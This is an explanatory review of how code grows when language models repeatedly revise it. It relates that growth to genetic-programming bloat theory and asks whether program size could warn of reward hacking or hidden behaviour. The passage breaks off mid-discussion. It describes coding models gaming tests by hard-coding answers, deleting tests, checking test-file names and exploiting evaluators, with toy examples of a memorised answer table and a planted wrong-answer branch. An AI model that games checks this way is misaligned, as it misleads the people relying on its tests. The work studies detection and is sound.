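# Code growth under repeated AI self-revision: bloat, reward hacking and hidden behaviour

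## The question and the terms it needs

Code growth under repeated AI self-revision is the tendency of a program to get longer when a language model repeatedly rewrites it, often without making it work better. Researchers have known of a similar effect since the 1990s in genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by random variation and selection. They call it bloat, which means growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness, the score the search uses to rank programs.

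It is an open question whether the theory of bloat explains what language models do to code. Code growth may also matter in practice, because coding systems sometimes game the tests that judge them, and a long program has plenty of room for behaviour its checkers never see. If these problems reliably came with extra size, line count would be a useful warning sign, since measuring it takes almost no effort and no understanding of the program.

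### Measuring one function four ways

"Longer" is less clear than it sounds. The blog post *write better code* (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, a puzzle about numbers whose digits add up to 30. Claude's first answer contained this helper (leaving out its one-line description):

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    return sum(int(digit) for digit in str(n))
```

The next revision did the same job by arithmetic. Written out as a function of its own, with a variable renamed, it reads:

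```python
def digit_sum(n):
    tally = 0
    while n:
        tally += n % 10
        n //= 10
    return tally
```

The first version turns the number into text and adds up the characters. The second takes the last digit, adds it to a tally, cuts it off and repeats. Both are right for every number in the puzzle, which runs from 1 to 100,000. The growth ratio, meaning the size of the later version divided by the size of the first, depends on the ruler:

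| Measure | One-liner | Loop | Growth ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines | 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Syntax-tree nodes | 15 | 21 | 1.4 |
| Compressed size in bytes (zlib) | about 60 | about 76 | 1.3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

The syntax tree is the nested structure that Python builds when it parses source code. Each name, constant, operator, call and statement is a node. The count above leaves out the markers that distinguish reading a variable from writing it. Spreading the one-liner over five lines would not change its tree.

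Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. *Breakpoint* (2025), a benchmark for code-repairing agents, gives the formula M = E − N + 2P, where E is the number of possible jumps between blocks of code, N is the number of blocks and P is the number of separate pieces, usually one. The loop version has four blocks (set the tally to zero, test `n`, run the loop body, return) and four jumps, so M = 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. The usual shortcut is to count the decisions and add one. *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual for the Python tool Radon, counts the `for` inside the one-liner as a loop, so both versions score 2. A tool that skipped such expressions would give the one-liner a score of 1 and report that complexity had doubled.

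Compressed size barely increases when code is copied and pasted, which is one of the most common ways for code to grow. A compressor like zlib replaces a repeated stretch of text with a short pointer to the earlier copy. Pasting in the loop version a second time under a new name would double the lines and the nodes but add fewer than ten bytes to the compressed size.

Measuring code length in lines requires defining a line. Radon counts total lines, source lines and logical lines separately, where a logical line contains exactly one statement. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) uses logical lines because formatting and comments do not affect them, and reports them alongside cyclomatic complexity to distinguish length from structure. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025), which has a model evolve parts of a search algorithm, limits lines rather than tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) because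 longer variable names increase the token count.

How much this matters on real code is disputed. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found about one decision for every four executable lines in one large, mature library, a ratio regular enough to make the two measures "almost interchangeable". The R² was 0.925, although the regression forces the line through zero, which tends to inflate R². Code written with a model's help may not keep the same proportion. In *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021), programmers who used a code-generating plugin produced programs about four lines longer on average, with no significant difference in cyclomatic complexity. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a comparison in which models wrote code "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions.

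When code size and complexity rise together, measuring complexity may add no information beyond size. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) notes that several classic complexity measures no longer correlated with software faults once researchers held size constant. Anyone who proposes complexity as a warning sign should therefore first check that it predicts problems better than a line count does.

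### Three kinds of repeated revision

The same growth ratio can come out of very different procedures.

In an unselected chain, every new version replaces the old one, whatever its score. *write better code* describes one such chain, in which the author replied to each of Claude's programs with the title phrase, four times in all. The first revision ran 2.7 times as fast as the original. The second crashed until the author repaired it, and then ran 5.1 times as fast. The third was slower, at 4.1 times, and the fourth reached roughly 100 times. By then the program also had metrics logging, a shutdown handler and a decorated results table, none of which the puzzle required.

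Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran the same sort of loop under controlled conditions, with 50 coding problems and twelve turns. From the second turn on, the model received only its own last output and an instruction to improve it, without the original problem. Growth in such a chain reflects how the model responds to a request for "better" code, because the loop doesn't discard worse versions. The model's input may also no longer show what the code was for. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, also left out selection in their chains of 300 edits, arguing that it makes the model's own habits hard to tell from the effects of the score. They still rejected programs that broke the rules of the language, so "unselected" means unselected for performance.

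In a scored search, an evaluator scores the versions and the better ones are revised further. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, works this way. It keeps a population of programs, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator supplied by the user scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Scored search is the closest relative of genetic programming. A program that has grown in a scored search has also survived selection, so the added code either helped its score or did too little harm to get the program eliminated.

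An evolutionary search also accumulates fewer edits than its length suggests. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) traced 121 such searches of 100 iterations each. The winning program was typically only four to six edits from the starting one, because most iterations went into branches that led nowhere. In a twelve-turn chain, each of the eleven revisions builds on the last, so comparing the two by number of rounds would be misleading.

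An extension task adds new requirements in each round. In one example from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second round adds support for JavaScript and C++, the third adds structural pattern matching, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds support for Go, Rust and Java. The agent extends its own earlier code throughout and never sees the tests.

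A growth ratio means almost nothing by itself here, because a tool that supports six languages should be longer than a tool that supports one. Interpreting it requires a baseline, such as a human solution to the same requirements, or a measure of waste. Orlanski and colleagues measure the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, and the share of complexity in already complex functions. They measure these separately because either can rise without the other.

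The revision procedure can affect code growth more than the task does. In *AdaExplore* (2026), a model generated fast routines for graphics processors in two ways. The programs grew more than fourfold when the model kept patching successive versions of one program, but hardly at all when the search periodically started over.

### Scores, gaming and hidden behaviour

The visible score is the score on the tests or evaluator that the revising system is optimised against. The held-out score comes from tests that the system doesn't see and isn't selected on. The visible score can rise while the held-out score falls. On one programming-contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that one search framework gained 1,606 rating points on the held-out tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its visible score had risen.

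Reward hacking is raising the visible score by means that defeat the purpose of the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes it as taking shortcuts that satisfy a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective. In code, these shortcuts include hard-coding an answer, deleting a test, or adding a branch that checks for the name of a test file. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the last of these as a sign of reward hacking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve candidates that returned an unexpected type of value, which caused the evaluator to wrongly give them a high score.

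A gap between the two scores is evidence of hacking but can mislead. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, holds back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and treats a program that passes all the visible tests but fails a held-out one as a potential hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that this pattern alone does not prove hacking, and an honest program that mishandles a rare case would look the same. Held-out tests can also miss hacks, since agents in *EvilGenie* often mixed a genuine algorithm with hacks and so passed many of them. Some shortcuts, such as editing the test file, leave no trace in the program.

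Hidden behaviour is anything a program does on some inputs that its tests and reviewers have not observed, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, both versions of `digit_sum` fail on negative numbers. The one-liner stops with an error at the minus sign, while the loop never stops, because in Python −1 divided by 10 rounds down to −1 again. Tests drawn from the puzzle's range would never reveal this. MITRE's *CWE-912*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the narrower term "hidden functionality" as features that are undocumented, outside the specification and not reachable in any obvious way. This includes programmers' jokes and hard-coded accounts as well as malicious code. The entry's first example is a single added line that emails credit card numbers to the developer.

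Useless code, code that games a test and code that conceals a behaviour are easy to confuse, and the digit function can show all of them. Suppose someone adds `length = len(str(n))` to the loop version and never uses the result. That line is inert code: removing it changes no output on the inputs considered. Genetic programming calls such code introns, and whatever is left over is the effective code. Now suppose the visible tests try only 7, 48 and 399:

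```python
def digit_sum(n):
    return {7: 7, 48: 12, 399: 21}[n]
```

This code passes all the tests but fails on every number they don't include. None of it is inert, because each entry adds a point to the score. It is also slightly smaller and simpler than a genuine one-line solution, with 13 syntax-tree nodes instead of 15 and a cyclomatic complexity of 1 instead of 2.

For the last case, put these two lines at the top of either honest version:

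```python
    if n == 71993:
        return 30
```

The right answer is 29. The addition doesn't raise the score on any test. A set of a hundred random tests from the puzzle's range would catch it about once in a thousand attempts.

The categories overlap in one case. If a set of tests leaves out 71,993, those two lines are inert, because deleting them changes no test result. MITRE's *CWE-1164* defines irrelevant code more strictly, as code whose removal would have no impact on functionality or correctness, but tests only check the inputs they try. So if a measurement finds that half of a program is inert, that half may be harmless clutter, or the tests may have missed the inputs for which it matters. This is presumably why MITRE advises looking for hidden functionality by running the program, recording which code the tests exercise, and reading the rest closely.

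### The argument for size as a warning

With these terms, the case for watching program size has four premises:

1. Code grows under repeated revision.
2. The growth outruns the gains.
3. The surplus is bloat in the genetic programming sense, so the mechanisms that theory describes produce it.
4. Gamed or hidden code shows up as surplus size.

Conclusion: growth is an early warning that a program games its tests or does something its checkers cannot see.

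The first premise can be tested by measurement, though the answer may differ between kinds of revision. Testing the second also requires deciding what counts as a gain. In *write better code*, the first program was already correct, so the later versions were no more correct, but they were much faster.

Premises 3 and 4 are independent. Bloat theory could fully explain the surplus even if the surplus were only harmless unused variables and wordy phrasing. Gamed code could be longer than honest code for reasons unrelated to bloat, such as the space taken up by a table of memorised answers. It can also be short, as the three-entry table shows.

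The first three premises can work against the conclusion. If nearly all revised code grows, honest code grows too, and most alarms triggered by growth will be false. Growth can serve as a warning only if gamed or concealing programs grow more than honest programs revised in the same way for the same number of rounds, which is the comparative form of premise 4. For the warning to be early, the extra growth must also appear before a held-out test or a careful reader would have found the problem.

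## Bloat in genetic programming and its causes

The argument's third premise is that surplus code in AI-revised programs comes from the same mechanisms as bloat in genetic programming. Researchers have proposed at least four mechanisms for this bloat but have not settled how much each contributes.

### How genetic programming works

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree. The tree for `x*x - 1` has five nodes: the minus sign at the top (the root), the multiplication and the constant 1 below it, and two copies of `x` below the multiplication. The nodes at the ends of branches are inputs and constants, and the others are functions.

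Langdon, in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, had a computer search for a formula equal to x⁴ − x². The search went like this:

1. The computer generates 50 random trees from `x`, a stock of constants between −1 and 1, and the four arithmetic operations.
2. It runs each tree on ten values of `x` and records the average error, which serves as the fitness score (a smaller error is better).
3. To choose a parent, it draws seven trees at random and takes the best of them. This is tournament selection.
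4. For 90% of the new trees, it picks a random node in each of two parents and replaces the branch at that node in one parent with a copy of the branch from the other. This is crossover. The remaining 10% are plain copies of a parent.
5. The 50 new trees replace the old ones, and the computer returns to step 2, for up to 600 rounds, or generations.

Many systems also use mutation, which replaces a random branch with a newly generated one or changes a single node. Some use fitness-proportional selection instead of tournaments, so a program with twice the fitness is twice as likely to become a parent.

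Crossover cuts anywhere, without regard to what the code does. Suppose it swaps the `1` in `x*x - 1` for the `x + 1` in another program:

```
parents:    x*x - 1              5 nodes
            (x + 1) * (x*x)      7 nodes

children:   x*x - (x + 1)        7 nodes
            1 * (x*x)            5 nodes
```

Langdon's system would keep only one of these children. Together, the two children have the same total size as their parents, 12, because a swap only moves code around. The expression `1 * (x*x)` already contains inert code, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

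In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) recall the "bafflement of many researchers" at finding that, after enough generations, the overwhelming majority of the code in evolved programs had no effect on what the programs did.

### Code that never runs and code that runs without effect

Some inert code never runs. This tree has a branch of that kind:

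```
if
├── <
│   ├── *
│   │   ├── x
│   │   └── x
│   └── 0
├── *            <- never runs
│   ├── x
│   └── 7
└── +
    ├── x
    └── 1
```

The `if` runs `x * 7` when the condition holds and `x + 1` otherwise. The program checks the condition every time, but no real number has a square below zero, so `x * 7` never runs and the program always returns `x + 1`. Only three of the twelve nodes affect the output.

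Other inert code runs every time and still makes no difference:

```
+
├── x
└── *
    ├── 0
    └── -
        ├── x
        └── 7
```

This program subtracts 7 from `x`, multiplies the result by zero and adds that to `x`. It always returns `x`, so six of its seven nodes are inert. A tool that records which lines or nodes run would find the dead branch in the `if` program but miss the inert nodes here, because they all run.

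Code that is safe to remove is not always safe to change. In the program `x + 0*(x - 7)`, crossover could replace `x - 7` with any other formula, and the program would still return `x`. But if crossover replaced the 0 with a 2, the program would return `x + 2*(x - 7)`. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, uses the word "intron" more narrowly than usual, only for branches like `x - 7`, which cannot affect the output even if crossover alters them.

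Banzhaf and Bakurov describe bloat in tree programs as mostly "semantic", meaning that the useless code is connected to the output but the values it computes don't affect it. Both examples fit this description. When programs are lists of instructions, more of the useless code is structural, such as an instruction that stores a number the program never uses. The unused `length` variable added to the digit function earlier is also structural, and a simple analysis can find it without running the program.

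To measure semantic bloat, Banzhaf and Bakurov recorded the output of every branch on all the training inputs, then replaced each branch with the smallest one that gave the same outputs. On the zero-multiplication tree, this would leave just `x`. On five benchmark datasets, they found that the trees kept growing while containing much smaller effective programs. As with any test-based measure of inert code, the result holds only for the inputs tried.

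### Protection from damage

Most random changes to a working program harm it or have no effect. Once a search has stopped finding improvements, a program's lineage survives mainly by producing children that are no worse than their parents. This favours programs with a lot of inert code, because a random change is more likely to fall where it does no harm. Langdon traces the idea to Andrew Singleton, citing two 1994 accounts by other researchers.

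Suppose a program has 40 nodes, of which 20 are effective. A random cut hits effective code half the time. If the same 20 effective nodes are in a 400-node program, a cut hits them only 5% of the time. The longer program is no better at the task, but more of its children are as good as it is. If long parents tend to have long children, the average size goes up every generation.

This advantage depends on each program being cut only once, however long it is. If mutation instead changes every node independently with probability m, the chance that all E effective nodes survive is (1 − m)^E, regardless of the amount of inert code. With m at 1% and 20 effective nodes, about 82% of children escape damage whether the program has 40 nodes or 400. Stevenson (2023), in *The Struggle for Existence*, found that bloat helped programs written as lists of instructions when mutation struck once per program,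 but not when it could strike at each instruction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the benefit disappears when the theory implies it should.

In 2002, Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn tested the theory another way, by adding mutations that change a single node and so cannot alter a program's size directly. The programs grew more anyway, as one would expect if inert code protects against damage, since protection is more useful when damage is more frequent. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites an observation that pruning this inert code, known as introns, in each generation made the search perform significantly worse. But Banzhaf and Bakurov note that programs protected from damage are also hard to improve.

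In *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) tested the protective explanation in a variety of experiments and found it incomplete. Langdon also objects that it gives no rate of growth, and that people who reasoned from it wrongly predicted exponential growth.

### Removal bias

Soule also proposed, with James Foster, a mechanism that depends on where inert code sits. Everything beneath an inert node is inert too (as long as the code only returns a value), so inert code collects towards the bottom of the tree, where branches are small. A small branch removed by crossover is therefore more likely to be inert than a large one. But the branch that replaces it comes from a different program and can be any size.

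Suppose the average inserted branch has ten nodes. A child that loses a three-node branch gains seven nodes on average and probably still works, while one that loses a 30-node branch shrinks by 20 and has probably lost something important. Selection then removes more of the children that shrank, so the survivors are longer on average than their parents, even though crossover itself adds no code on average.

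Soule and Heckendorn found the asymmetry that removal bias predicts. The larger the branch that crossover removed, the worse the effect on fitness, while the size of the added branch had a much weaker relationship with fitness. In *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers*, Langdon tested an operator that checks the size of the removed branch before choosing a replacement, to avoid inserting a much larger one. Programs grew considerably less, with no loss of performance. This result is consistent with removal bias but doesn't rule out other causes, because the operator also makes it harder for a population to reach long programs by any other route.

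Langdon's 2017 runs suggest that removal bias can contribute fairly little to bloat. In one typical run, he examined 6,695 children that were less fit than their parents. About half (3,428) were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, and 2,018 were larger. But 90% of those root parents were already smaller than the population average, usually by far more than the damaging crossover removed. So most of the size difference came from short parents having more damaged children, which is closer to the protection theory.

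### More long programs than short ones

*Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) attributes bloat to the fact that there are usually many more long programs than short ones that produce any given behaviour. This explanation doesn't require inert code to protect anything. With four two-input functions and six inputs, for example, there are 144 possible trees with three nodes, 6,912 with five and 414,720 with seven. For long trees, each additional function multiplies the number by nearly 96.

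According to Langdon, the share of programs with any given fitness hardly changes with length beyond a certain size. Since the total number of programs grows roughly exponentially with size, so does the number that match the best score so far. Each behaviour has a shortest program, but programs with that behaviour can be arbitrarily long. A search that can't find anything better therefore drifts among equally good programs, nearly all of which are long.

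Langdon and Poli tested whether selection caused programs to grow. They used the artificial ant, a standard problem in which a program steers a simulated ant along a broken trail of food, and compared runs that selected parents by fitness with runs that did not. They found that fitness-based selection caused the tendency to grow. Walter Tackett had reached a similar result in 1994. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, he found that average growth was proportional to the strength of selection, and that there was no bloat when the search ignored fitness completely.

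These experiments rule out the idea that crossover alone makes programs longer. They do not show that Langdon and Poli are right about what selection does, because the protection, removal-bias and crossover-bias theories all need selection too. Their explanation also relies on long programs being much more numerous, yet the programs in the unselected runs did not move towards greater length. This is probably because crossover does not sample the space of programs evenly. It keeps the average size constant, whereas the argument from numbers assumes an unbiased search. Soule and Heckendorn, who called Langdon and Poli's explanation "drift", thought that their own results on removed and added branches counted against it.

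The argument applies much more widely than the others. Langdon and colleagues conclude that, in the absence of bias, bloat is in general inherent in any search technique whose solutions can vary in length. The reasoning does not depend on trees or crossover, but it does assume that the method for making new programs is not strongly biased towards longer or shorter ones, which would have to be checked for each method.

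### Crossover bias

Although crossover leaves the average size alone, it changes the spread of sizes. Dignum and Poli, in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, studied populations in which every program had the same fitness, so that only crossover could affect size. Their formula for the eventual share of trees containing n functions is

Pr(n) = (1 − ap) · C(an + 1, n) · (1 − p)^((a−1)n + 1) · p^n

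Here a is the number of inputs each function takes, C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from m, and p depends on the starting average size. For two-input functions and a starting average of 15 nodes, p ≈ 0.358, and the formula predicts that about 18% of programs have a single node and about 40% have five or fewer. A long tail of large programs keeps the average at 15. In simulations with 100,000 programs, the distribution closely matched the formula, and the average after 500 generations was 14.49.

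A program with one node can't solve any interesting problem. When selection is switched back on, it discards most of these tiny programs and picks parents from the longer ones. Crossover between those parents produces many more tiny programs and some even longer ones, and selection discards the tiny ones again. On this theory, bloat happens because crossover keeps producing short programs that perform poorly.

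In one test, Dignum and Poli gave every program the same fitness but stopped any program from becoming a parent once the search had produced it a certain number of times. There are few different short programs, so the short ones came up repeatedly and lost their chance to reproduce. Average size rose, and it rose faster when the limit was stricter. Discarding short programs is therefore enough to make a population grow, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the growth in an ordinary run comes from this. The theory also doesn't explain bloat in systems without crossover.

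### How selection changes the average size

A short equation constrains all these explanations. Each program in a population has a size s and a fitness score f, with population averages s̄ and f̄. Under fitness-proportional selection, a program's chance of becoming a parent is its fitness divided by the population's total fitness. The expected size of a parent is therefore the average of s × f, divided by f̄.

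Now assume that crossover is symmetric, meaning that the choice of cut points doesn't depend on which parent comes first. Both parents come from the same pool, so the branch that crossover removes is on average the same size as the branch it inserts. The expected size of a child then equals the expected size of a parent:

expected new average size = average(s × f) / f̄

Subtracting the old average gives the expected change:

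expected change = (average(s × f) − s̄ × f̄) / f̄ = Cov(s, f) / f̄

The covariance, Cov(s, f), is positive when larger programs tend to have higher fitness. Here is the calculation for four programs:

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Size × fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 1/8 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 2/8 | 40 |
| 30 | 2 | 2/8 | 60 |
| 40 | 3 | 3/8 | 120 |

The average size is 25, the average fitness is 2, and the average of size times fitness is 230 / 4 = 57.5. The covariance is 57.5 − 25 × 2 = 7.5, so the expected growth is 7.5 / 2 = 3.75 nodes, and the next generation should average 28.75. If all four programs had a fitness of 2, the covariance and the expected growth would both be zero, which is the pattern in the ant runs without selection.

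Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, showed that the general form of this size equation follows from Price's theorem, a rule about evolving populations that George Price published in the early 1970s. They used this result to set a penalty on program size. Price's theorem has a second term for changes that happen while parents produce children. That term averages zero with symmetric crossover, but it may not with other ways of making new programs. If every child in the example were two nodes longer than its parent, the expected growth would be 3.75 + 2 = 5.75. Programs can therefore grow without selection if the method of revision tends to add code.

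The equation does not show why larger programs are fitter. They may do more of the task, in which case the growth is useful and isn't bloat. Or the low-scoring programs may be damaged ones that happen to be short, as protection, removal bias and crossover bias all imply for different reasons. All three produce the same positive covariance, so they can't be told apart by the rise in average size. Separating them requires changing the operators, as Stevenson did and as Soule and Heckendorn did, or looking at which children fail.

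The equation constrains Langdon and Poli's explanation more tightly. It has no term for the greater number of long programs, so with symmetric crossover that number can affect average size only by creating a link between size and fitness.

### How fast programs grow

Langdon and Poli's approach leads to a prediction of how fast trees grow. In earlier experiments with ordinary crossover, trees became about one level deeper per generation. A typical random tree of two-input functions has a depth of about 2√(πn), where n is the number of functions, so doubling the depth from 100 to 200 raises the number of functions from about 800 to about 3,200. If evolved trees have similar shapes to random ones and their depth increases steadily, their size should eventually grow with the square of the number of generations. Smaller trees should grow more slowly than that.

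Langdon tested this with ten runs on each of two problems, limiting each program to a million nodes. One problem was the x⁴ − x² formula. The other was the 6-multiplexer, a logic problem with four data inputs and two address inputs, in which the program must output the data input that the address selects. The fitness score is the number of the 64 possible input combinations that the program gets right.

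| | x⁴ − x² | 6-multiplexer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs in the population | 50 | 500 |
| Levels of depth gained per generation | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Growth exponent, generations 12–50 | about 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Growth exponent over the longest period | 1.9 (to generation 400) | 1.5 (to generation 600) |

The formula runs came close to quadratic growth (an exponent of 2), although individual runs varied widely and one of the ten never bloated because its population got stuck on a three-node program. Doubling the number of generations makes programs about 3.7 times as long at an exponent of 1.9 and about 2.8 times as long at 1.5.

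The multiplexer runs fell short of the prediction, and Langdon ruled out chance and insufficient tree size as reasons. The remaining difference was in the scoring. A formula's error can nearly always shrink slightly, so there is nearly always some difference in fitness for selection to act on. A multiplexer program can't score above 64, so once most of the population has that score, most tournaments are ties, and the winner is chosen at random.

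Longer runs on another formula problem, in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019), are consistent with this. Each run found several hundred or more small improvements, and the trees kept growing. Even in these runs, all the programs in a population of 500 sometimes had the same fitness, which did not happen in larger populations.

### What happens when everyone has the same score

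In 2017 Langdon returned to the 6-multiplexer with populations of 500, crossover but no mutation, and up to 10,000 generations. The first of these runs ended after 5,355 generations, when crossover produced a tree above the million-node limit. Effective code in that run averaged about 497 instructions, and almost all the rest was inert.

Langdon shows two typical programs with perfect scores. The one from generation 400 had 111 effective instructions out of 15,495, and the one from generation 500 had 141 out of 16,831. By generation 4,000 the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, yet all the effective code in the population fitted into the same 721 positions near the root. Nearly all the programs had 82 effective nodes in common.

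Introns in Langdon's narrow sense were too few to explain why crossover so rarely did damage. Much of the protection came from branches whose output was the same for all 64 input combinations. Such constants form easily in deep trees because a logic function usually passes on less information than it receives. An input carries 64 bits over the 64 cases, but combining two different inputs with AND leaves about 52. After enough steps no information is left, and changes far below the root no longer affect its output.

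In the 500 generations after the population first converged on a perfect score, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code beneath a constant. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the resulting children lost their perfect score, compared with roughly 40% of the children from the other 0.4% of crossovers, about two per generation. Langdon also found almost exactly one complete solution per tree for thousands of generations, so the programs were not protected by spare copies of the whole solution.

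That first convergence came at generation 312. Afterwards, about a third of generations contained only perfect programs, and another 28% contained just one imperfect program. When only one program in 500 is imperfect, it appears in only about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments needed to choose parents for the next generation, and the rest choose parents at random. With so little variation in fitness, the covariance in the size equation is close to zero and growth slows.

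Growth does not stop at once, because the occasional faulty child usually has a short parent and is short itself. Removing it raises the average size slightly, and over thousands of generations this adds up. But as the trees get larger, even the smallest contain enough inert code to be safe, so faulty children become even rarer. In a generation without any, the expected change in average size is zero, and the average is as likely to fall as to rise. Langdon saw it fall substantially over many generations, in stretches too long to be a simple random walk, and could not find out why.

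A random walk in program size would end if every program in the population shrank to a single node, because crossover could then only swap one leaf for another and the programs could never grow again. Mathematicians call this kind of process a gambler's ruin, after a gambler who makes fair bets but must stop when his money runs out. A population is unlikely to reach that point while selection is still on, because crossover starts breaking programs again as they shrink. Differences in fitness then return, and selection pushes the size back up.

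Langdon used this to estimate the tree size at which growth should stop. If the effective core has C nodes and a tree has S, a random cut hits the core with probability C/S, so a population of N programs has about N × C/S hits per generation. This falls below one when S exceeds N × C, which for these runs is 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes.

To test the estimate, Langdon ran ten populations of only 50 programs for 100,000 generations with no size limit. The predicted turning point was about 25,000 nodes. The largest tree in each run was far bigger, with between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. But by the end of every run, the average size had fallen to 6% or less of that run's maximum. Across all runs and generations, the median of the average size was 42,507 nodes, less than twice the prediction. Only two of the ten populations solved the problem.

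## How much code grows when a language model revises it

The argument's first two premises are that code grows under repeated revision and that it grows more than it improves. The clearest evidence for both comes from chains of revisions with no selection between versions, where one model's code grew more than fortyfold and stopped passing its tests. In the largest study of searches that score candidate programs, the winning program was typically either a third longer than the starting one or no longer at all. For tasks that extend existing code, the evidence is about how much of the code is duplicated or tangled.

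### Twelve rounds of "make it better"

Javaji and colleagues ran their twelve-turn chains on data-science problems in Python, with four models and five instructions. Three of the instructions were vague: improve the code, make it better, or refine it. The other two asked for maximum speed or maximum readability. At each turn the researchers ran the problem's tests and counted the lines of code. These are some of the average growth ratios:

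| Model and instruction | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 7 | Turn 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, "make it better" | 2.5 | 9.4 | 44.3 | 48.6 | 43.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, "refine it" | 1.6 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 39.9 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, "improve it" | 2.2 | 6.3 | 27.6 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maximum speed | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, "refine it" | 5.9 | 11.6 | 15.8 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
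| Llama 3.1 8B, "improve it" | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

Code from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, grew about 34-fold under the other two vague instructions. Code from GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four models, grew less than fivefold. Claude's code ended up almost twice as long under "refine it" as under "improve it", even though the two instructions mean nearly the same thing.

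When told to "make it better", Claude expanded its programs to 44 times their original length in four revisions, and the other seven revisions made no lasting difference to length. The researchers capped each reply at 10,000 tokens, which may partly explain why growth levelled off. At ten tokens a line, a reply could hold about a thousand lines, so a 20-line first answer couldn't have grown more than about fiftyfold.

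A problem with a very short first answer can dominate the average growth ratio. If four programs double in length and a fifth grows from 3 lines to 300, the average is 21.6.

Meanwhile, the code solved fewer of the problems. Claude and GPT-OSS-20B did best on the first turn, where Claude solved 90% of the problems in one condition, but their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. The two weaker models started lower, also declined and didn't recover.

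This is strong evidence against open-ended requests for improvement, but the study's design made failure likely. If the first answer passed every test, revisions couldn't improve its score. Later turns also left out the original problem, so the model had no information about which function names or output format the tests required.

In one chain that the researchers describe in detail, Llama wrote a correct plotting program on the first turn, and its later versions passed the tests on nine of the remaining eleven turns. The two failures came from a missing function name and an unclosed string, not from mistakes about how to draw the plot. A second model, acting as judge, still cut its rating of how well the code suited the size of the problem from 7 out of 10 to 1 or 2. Over-engineering and failed tests were separate problems in this chain. The overall pass rates don't distinguish code that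 lost its required interface from code with faulty logic.

In one case from the same study, growth accompanied better results. On 50 hard mathematics problems, the researchers told models to explain each step in more detail. GPT-OSS-20B's answers grew 37.8-fold in words, and 74% were correct on the last turn. Llama reached 82% under the same instruction, although its accuracy across all instructions had started at only 6.9%. A monitor that treated this growth as a sign of decline would have been wrong, though written solutions aren't programs and the instruction asked for extra length.

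### Chains that settle down

Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, found much less growth. They had GPT-5.1 refactor each of 230 Java files for readability five times in a row. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. The files came from a public collection of textbook algorithms, were 50 to 200 lines long and already followed good practice, so little needed fixing.

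The average number of lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, rose from a little under 60 to about 73, a growth ratio of roughly 1.3. The model rewrote the most code in the first round, when only 45% of lines survived unchanged. That share rose in each later round, to 76%, 86%, 89% and finally 92%. Even in the last round, the model was still making small edits to code it had already cleaned up several times.

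Much of the added length came from splitting methods (Java's name for functions) into smaller ones. The average file went from 3.1 methods to about 6. Each extra method needs at least an opening line and a closing brace, and usually a line that calls it, so three extra methods account for about nine of the roughly 16 extra lines. Whether this is bloat depends on whether the smaller methods are easier to read, which the researchers didn't test with readers.

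Peitek and colleagues also started from damaged copies of the files, some with meaningless names and others without comments. These copies also ended up with about 73 code lines and six methods, which suggests that growth stops once the code reaches a form the model tends to favour. When the prompt emphasised naming, length barely changed, but the model still renamed things on about 20% of lines in the later rounds. They report that refactoring rarely broke programs, though every round broke some.

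These files may have grown so little because Peitek and colleagues started with complete files, which make the program's purpose clear and leave less to add. The readability prompt alone is a less likely explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4's code still grew nearly tenfold when Javaji and colleagues asked it for maximum readability. Peitek and colleagues also used a newer model and set it to vary its output as little as possible, and we can't separate these effects by comparing the two studies.

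Gurkan and colleagues ran chains of 300 edits, in which the programs settled even more firmly. The programs steer an agent around a grid, using a small language with commands such as `IF`, `WHILE` and `TURN_LEFT`. They tried 50 wordings of the request to change a program, each on three starting programs. To compare structures, they replaced details such as directions and actions with placeholders, so two programs that differed only in turning left or right counted as the same.

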